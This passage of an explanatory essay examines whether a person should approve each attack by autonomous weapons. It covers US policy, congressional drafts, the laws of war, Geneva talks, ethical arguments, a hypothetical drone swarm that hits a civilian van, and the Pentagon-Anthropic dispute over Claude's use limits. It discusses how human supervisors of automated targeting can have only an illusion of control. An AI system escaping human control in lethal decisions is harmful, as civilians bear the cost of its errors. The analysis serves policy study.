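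The current directive may already cover this case. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. If a program selects the targets, the drones and the program together seem to count as an autonomous weapon. It would still be useful for the directive to say so explicitly, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, and a supplier could use those exclusions to argue that the directive doesn't cover its software.

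The proposal is less clear about software that recommends targets for a person to approve. CSIS writes that any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction" would fall under the directive. But its proposed definition covers only agents that can attack without further intervention, which would exclude a program that mislabels a truck and shows it to a pilot for approval. To cover that program, the Pentagon would have to regulate targeting software separately or treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

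Just Security prefers to keep the existing classes and clarify them. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The commander has selected a "specific target group", so the attack begins as semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers those attacks or whether the swarm is now choosing its own targets. A clearer rule might make the selection expire once the formation breaks up or a set time has passed.

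### What Congress may add

The Senate committee's draft would turn some of the directive's policy into law and add new requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, give the people in control adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic used to select targets. Such records would have helped investigators in Zaporizhzhia, who had to work out from wreckage what the Russian drone was searching for.

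An incident repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so it would include some bad attacks that people stopped in time. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

The draft also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. These help when the software fails but the radio link still works. Jamming is common in war, however, and if it cuts the link, nobody can take manual control. To cover that case, a law would also have to require a fail-safe state that works without a person, such as holding fire.

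If the supervision rule applied to every autonomous weapon, it might be hard to reconcile with weapons like the Harpy, which nobody can recall after launch. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop the use of autonomous weapons. It also kept the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft categorically bans the use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

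Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's previous update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could still help by writing the central role of people into law. Other pressures can outweigh the military's strong interest in reliability, as when the Army fielded its oversensitive Patriot interface.

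On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill that draws on its own version and the one the House passed in July. The announcement doesn't list which provisions on autonomous weapons the bill keeps, so the committee's June draft shows what the committee wanted but may not match what the law will require. Both houses still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

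The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the availability of annual reports from the Pentagon's test office, which had removed its public reports from its website. Another section concerns a "test and evaluation repository" at the centre that manages the Pentagon's test facilities, which is different from the proposed repository for incidents.

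### What the laws of war demand

The laws of war apply to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, not to weapons. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon therefore has the same duties as one who fires a rifle. Additional Protocol I sets out three duties that are directly relevant to human control. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding on every country.

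*Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at military targets. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires them to treat that person as one. A soldier can recognise doubt without putting a number on it, but a program needs a threshold, and the protocol doesn't provide one. Suppose designers let a drone attack when it is at least 95% confident that a target is military. Even if its confidence scores are accurate, about one in twenty of the targets it rates at exactly 95% will not be military.

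*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The advantage of destroying a rocket launcher depends on the battle around it, so proportionality isn't a fixed ratio. A drone can count people near a launcher, but it may not detect that the launcher is out of ammunition or that the battle has ended. A commander can make the judgement before launch and confine the drone to conditions in which it will probably remain valid. That judgement becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies and the larger the area it covers.

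*Precautions* require the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew facing a missile may have only seconds, while analysts reviewing a list of suspected militants could take far longer over each name. Planners must also choose weapons and methods with a view to avoiding or minimising harm to civilians, which may mean using a drone that sends back video instead of one that doesn't.

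The protocol also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be disproportionate. This duty suits human-on-the-loop control, since a supervisor who sees a school bus enter the farmyard must stop the attack if possible. It is harder to apply when nobody is watching, because nobody receives the information that would show a need to stop.

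Armed forces have long used artillery shells and torpedoes that nobody can recall, and the law doesn't ban them for that reason. This counts against reading the law as requiring a person to watch and be able to step in throughout an attack. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, so little can change between the decision and the impact, while a Harpy can search for up to nine hours. A short flight time or a small, empty area can partly replace the ability to stop a weapon. A commander who has neither these limits nor that ability will struggle to show that the original judgement still held.

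Swarms also raise the problem of what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle how to count them. Britain and several other countries declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. If releasing twelve drones is a single attack, the commander can judge it as a whole before launch, but if each drone's strike is a separate attack, the commander may have to make twelve judgements about targets that nobody has yet found.

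Commanders must report breaches of the protocol to the competent authorities. This duty covers much less than an incident repository would, because an honest mistake or a near miss may not be a breach.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. They created an expert group in 2016. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define the weapons. A United Nations policy paper called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but the talks didn't produce one.

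The group works by consensus, so any participating country can block a text. In 2023 it agreed that control over these weapons is needed to comply with the laws of war, and that countries should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A limit on scale could restrict how many weapons a swarm contains or how many attacks it makes. But each country can decide when these limits are necessary, and the text isn't a treaty.

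In later drafts, the group's chair called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", which the United States preferred, with "control", which many other countries wanted. Like the directive's wording, it makes the standard depend on the situation. Neither the 2023 conclusions nor the drafts circulated in 2025 made approval of each attack a general rule.

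The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus, before its term ended at the treaty's 2026 review conference. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures. The talks could therefore lead to a treaty, a political declaration or no agreement, and for now countries are bound only by existing law.

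### Where the Red Cross, Britain, China and Russia differ

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for new binding rules since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It does not ask for a person to approve each attack. Its predictability test comes closest to a rule on emergent behaviour, since engineers might be able to predict each drone's actions well but not the group's.

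Britain opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle, a standard it set out in a 2022 policy on military AI. "Involvement" is looser than control and includes decisions during design and testing. Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient, and has preferred guidance on how to apply that law rather than a new treaty.

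China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. Its papers for the Geneva talks describe an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. This learning resembles emergent behaviour, but it occurs in one machine rather than through interaction within a group. China also describes an acceptable class of weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A Harpy fits neither class, because it doesn't learn and nobody can stop it.

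Russia considers existing law sufficient and opposes new binding rules. It accepts that people should control these weapons, but argues that each country should choose how, and that direct control isn't the only option. In 2023 and 2024 it was one of the few countries to vote against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons.

The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut show how much these positions differ. If Kokhanovskyy described them accurately, they searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with nobody able to intervene. The Red Cross's proposed rules would ban them because they targeted people. China's ban probably wouldn't cover them, since nothing suggests that they learned during the attack. Britain would have to decide whether choosing the place and time was enough human involvement. Under Russia's approach, the country that launched them would decide whether it had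 kept them under control.

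## Should a person approve every attack, or is supervision enough?

The law doesn't settle the question, so people argue about it on grounds of ethics and military need. Much of the argument is about the phrase *meaningful human control*, which Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced in 2013. The group called for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a deliberate human action to start each attack, and people who are accountable for the result. Most of the disagreement is about the requirement for a human action.

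To compare the main views, suppose a commander sends twelve drones to find and attack rocket launchers in a valley for an hour. One supervisor has 10 seconds to veto each attack. A drone mistakes a van carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher and reports it. Five other drones repeat the report, and their software counts each copy as a separate confirmation. At the same moment, another drone flags a real launcher. The supervisor checks the real launcher first and so, by the earlier time budget, could not veto the attack on the van until 15.5 seconds after the alert. But a drone hits the van at 10 seconds and kills four civilians.

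### Approval of each attack

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the 2016 Geneva talks, Roff and Moyes argue that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a person's order. The 1977 protocol places duties of care on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that a person has to judge each attack separately. A general who approves a whole campaign doesn't meet this standard, because he can't know what will be in the target area at the time of each attack. They accept that one attack can include several strikes, and that nobody has defined how far apart these may be. They want a rule on human control partly to stop armed forces from stretching the word "attack" until a single order covers an hour of strikes across a valley.

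In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), an American officer, describes a mistake he made while leading a Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. But he opposes letting it decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. A soldier infers intent from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where less can confuse them.

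His story also supports an objection to requiring human approval, since approval didn't prevent the mistake. Much like the van's supervisor, Ramos had several reports that agreed with one another but were wrong. Approval did mean that a person had made the decision, and he immediately told his commander that he was responsible for it.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger. If he is right, requiring a person to approve every attack could lead to more civilian deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) discuss his suggestion in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* and reply that a machine with a better average record can still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily spot. For example, researchers have tricked image-recognition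 software into labelling a school bus an ostrich. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person can see what the machine is targeting.

The argument from dignity applies even if machines make fewer mistakes than people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, holds that a decision to kill must be compatible with recognising the victim as a person. When a machine chooses the target, he argues, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. Susanne Burri objects that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her comparison treats killing as only a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out any moral weighing of the life at stake.

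The lion comparison also leaves out whoever released the lion. But this is a problem for Sparrow's argument too, because the commander decided to release the drones. Gunners who shell a trench rarely know who is in it, so the dignity argument either rules out much of ordinary warfare or needs a reason why a drone is worse than a shell. One possible reason is that the gunners at least chose which trench to shell.

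There is a more practical reason to require approval for attacks on people, even if not for attacks on objects. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) explains that attackers must spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Someone or something therefore has to notice when a soldier surrenders, which is not an issue when the target is an empty rocket launcher.

### Is pressing a button enough?

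People can come to approve attacks by reflex. Roff and Moyes don't count it as control if someone presses "fire" at a computer's prompt without understanding the situation. Noel Sharkey chairs a campaign group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) contrasts slow, deliberate reasoning with fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and overlooks missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like an enemy to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

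Sharkey therefore rejects both asking a person to approve the machine's chosen target and giving them a limited time to veto it. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which people who had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. He wants the person to know the target area, notice changes, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. His evidence against the veto is weaker. He blames it for the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, but it is unclear whether the crew that hit the Tornado approved the shot or failed to stop it.

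If the swarm had needed approval, it would have held fire on the van after 10 seconds. But when the supervisor reached the van's entry a few seconds later, the screen would have shown a launcher reported by six drones, and the supervisor might well have approved the attack. To meet Sharkey's standard, the supervisor would have needed to see the van and its surroundings, and have time to ask what else the pipes could be.

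### Supervision for some targets

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that a single rule for every weapon would be too loose or too strict. Requiring approval of each shot would rule out defences such as Phalanx, which have caused little controversy. They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets the level of human control, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale:

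| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible for targets that people located in advance, or where no civilians are present |
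| 4 | A program attacks unless a person vetoes | Unacceptable | Possible only for defence against objects |
| 5 | A program attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, apart from missions so narrow that a person has in effect chosen the targets |

Levels 1 and 2 would apply to every weapon unless countries agreed on an exception. For example, they might agree that a supervisor with a veto is enough when a weapon defends only against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough. An earlier version of the proposal, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, would have allowed supervision for any defence of occupied sites or vehicles. That could have included firing on infantry who attacked a base, a use the 2021 version excludes.

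Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the strongest objection to supervision. They warn that a supervisor may have only the illusion of control as weapons get faster, and that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. They would therefore let a supervisor rely on a veto only when no person is the target.

The Tornado shootdown suggests that this may not be enough. The Patriot battery was defending itself against what its computer had labelled a missile, so as far as the crew knew, the target was an object. A rule based on the kind of target would have permitted the shot. Only the rule on surroundings could have prevented it, since a sky with thousands of friendly flights is hardly orderly. Safety would therefore depend most on the "orderly enough" condition, which is also the vaguest.

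The rules are much clearer about the van. A person would have had to choose each target, rather than supervise with a veto, because the drones were on the offensive in an inhabited valley, looking for targets that nobody had located. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat swarming, loitering and learned decision-making as reasons for more human control, because these make a weapon less predictable.

### Control before the weapon takes off

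Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that people focus too much on the operator. She imagines a drone that asks for permission to strike a vehicle 15 seconds before it enters a residential area. The operator is still deciding with three seconds left. The drone fires anyway and kills six civilians. Most people would ask whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco would also examine the choices of the developers who set the limits on the drone's behaviour and the planner who allowed it to strike without an answer.

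She divides control into three stages: design and development, operational planning, and the engagement itself. Even a small design choice can affect the engagement. An operator told that a target is 95% likely to be hostile may respond differently from one told that there is a 5% chance it isn't.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, for testing control across all these stages.

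*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, software trained to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies gave good results, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To pass the tracking test, the software has to classify this case and a wide range of others correctly, not just those it has already processed.

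The swarm failed this test in a similar way. The commander wanted to destroy launchers and spare civilians, but the drones responded to the number of reports, which was as poor a guide as snow. They would have treated any false report as confirmed if it spread widely enough.

*Tracing* requires that people can always trace the system's actions to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". Recording someone's name on a form isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a person is in meaningful control if they can't appreciate the system's true capabilities.

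Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch government's "wider loop", under which human control at the planning stage is enough. They warn that a commander could claim that enough judgement went into the design and the plan, and then leave the weapon unsupervised. A plan that was sound at launch can be wrong an hour later if a bus has entered the target area. Roff and Moyes agree that control extends from design through to accountability, but they insist that control at higher levels can't replace judgement over each attack.

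Trabucco avoids this objection because she doesn't claim that any one stage is decisive or that all of them together guarantee meaningful control. As a result, she gives armed forces no threshold to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a better reply, because their tracking condition still applies after launch. A weapon that can't respond to the arrival of the bus fails that condition, however careful the planners were.

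### When the enemy is faster

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued for autonomy because it is faster. In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He also asked who could oppose a laser that automatically shoots down drones to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers.

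Trabucco, writing about weapons in general, accepts that requiring a person to authorise each attack would count as meaningful control, but thinks it would cancel much of the benefit of autonomy.

In the earlier illustrative error count, requiring approval meant that 19 valid attacks were lost for each wrongful one prevented. That loss would probably be far too great if the 19 targets were missiles heading for a barracks, but small if they were parked trucks.

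Michael's missile and laser are both defences against objects, for which Amoroso and Tamburrini would already allow supervision. His examples are a good argument against requiring approval everywhere, but not against requiring it before attacks on people. However, he also argues that nobody can list the exceptions in advance, saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. That is a serious problem for any treaty with a strict default, but a looser default would permit dangerous uses that nobody had foreseen.

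Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that keeping people in control limits the pace of fighting to human reaction times, which lowers the risk that opposing machines will start or escalate a war by accident. This works best if both sides accept the limit, because a country that slows down alone may lose.

Armed forces sometimes want a person to select targets. Britain's Brimstone missile originally had only one mode, in which it searched for its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently sought a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

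In the valley, requiring approval would not have delayed the attack on the real launcher. The supervisor could have approved it after 9.5 seconds, half a second before the swarm would have attacked without approval, and decided about the van afterwards. Speed would be a much stronger argument against requiring approval if the drones had found ten launchers about to fire, or if jamming had cut the link.

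### Who answers for the van?

Several people influenced the attack, and the supervisor had the least time to change it.

| Who | What they controlled | What could have prevented the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | How the drones combined reports | Recording where each report came from, so that copies didn't count as confirmations |
| Testers and reviewers | Which trials the swarm had to pass | Giving the whole group a false report and watching it spread |
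| Commander | The place, the hour and the number of supervisors | Requiring approval, or assigning a second supervisor |
| Supervisor | A 10-second veto over each attack | Checking the van before the real launcher |

An investigation could easily look only at the supervisor, the last person who could have stopped the attack. But nothing on the screen gave the supervisor a reason to check the van first, and having chosen to check something else, the supervisor had no time left to save it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding someone responsible without the relevant kind of control is unfair and may also fail in court. If armed forces do it anyway, a human on the loop may serve mainly to take the blame.

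In a well-known thought experiment, a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or the captain will have all the prisoners shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, because he created the choice. Whoever gave one supervisor two targets and 10 seconds had a similar role, though without the captain's cruelty.

That doesn't always excuse the supervisor. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty. A supervisor who knew that two simultaneous targets were too many, and told nobody, would share responsibility for the deaths. Designers would have to make such a check possible, and an army would also have to let the supervisor refuse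 the task.

Perhaps nobody would be criminally responsible. The commander could say that nobody had warned him about the copied reports, the engineers could say that they hadn't chosen the target, and the testers could say that they couldn't try everything. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this an *accountability gap*. It arises because convicting someone of a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge. Some propose that the state should pay for the damage regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation repairs harm but, unlike criminal law, doesn't condemn anyone.

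This gap also exists with human soldiers, since one who honestly mistook the van for a launcher probably wouldn't be guilty of a war crime. Carelessness by the people who designed or deployed the swarm would be a more promising basis for holding someone responsible. Roff and Moyes suggest building on existing ideas such as recklessness and dereliction of duty. Roff has compared autonomous weapons to navies' mine-hunting marine mammals, whose handlers could be held responsible for failing to train them properly.

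Requiring approval would make it clearer who acted, but not necessarily who was at fault. If the supervisor had approved the attack because six drones appeared to agree, investigators would know who approved it and when, but the engineers' mistake would still be the main cause.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum on 24 February 2026. If the company didn't give way, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to make it adapt its model.

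Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that it had not accepted. He also called its threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's latest contract wording made "virtually no progress" on either use.

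Earlier on the day Amodei refused, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* quotes him as saying it wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes". Michael later said Anthropic had offered exceptions for his missile scenario and for a drone swarm, but that he needed a supplier who wouldn't "wig out in the middle". Anthropic disputes parts of his account. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

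Neither side argued that a person should approve every attack. Amodei objected to the technology of the time, so his objection would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough, but he didn't specify an acceptable error rate. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which might not cover a supervised swarm like the one that hit the van. The Pentagon's phrase "human involvement" is just as vague, because it could include a commander's decision to launch.

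The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set the limits. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight, and that a contractor's restrictions could disrupt an operation. Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer shouldn't supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. Permission for "all lawful purposes" allows a great deal when the law requires neither approval nor supervision of each attack. The dispute was mainly about future weapons, since there is no public sign that the Pentagon uses any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

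Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) attributed the breakdown to the two exceptions it had requested. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to challenge the designation in court.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August, a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"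 during military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree.
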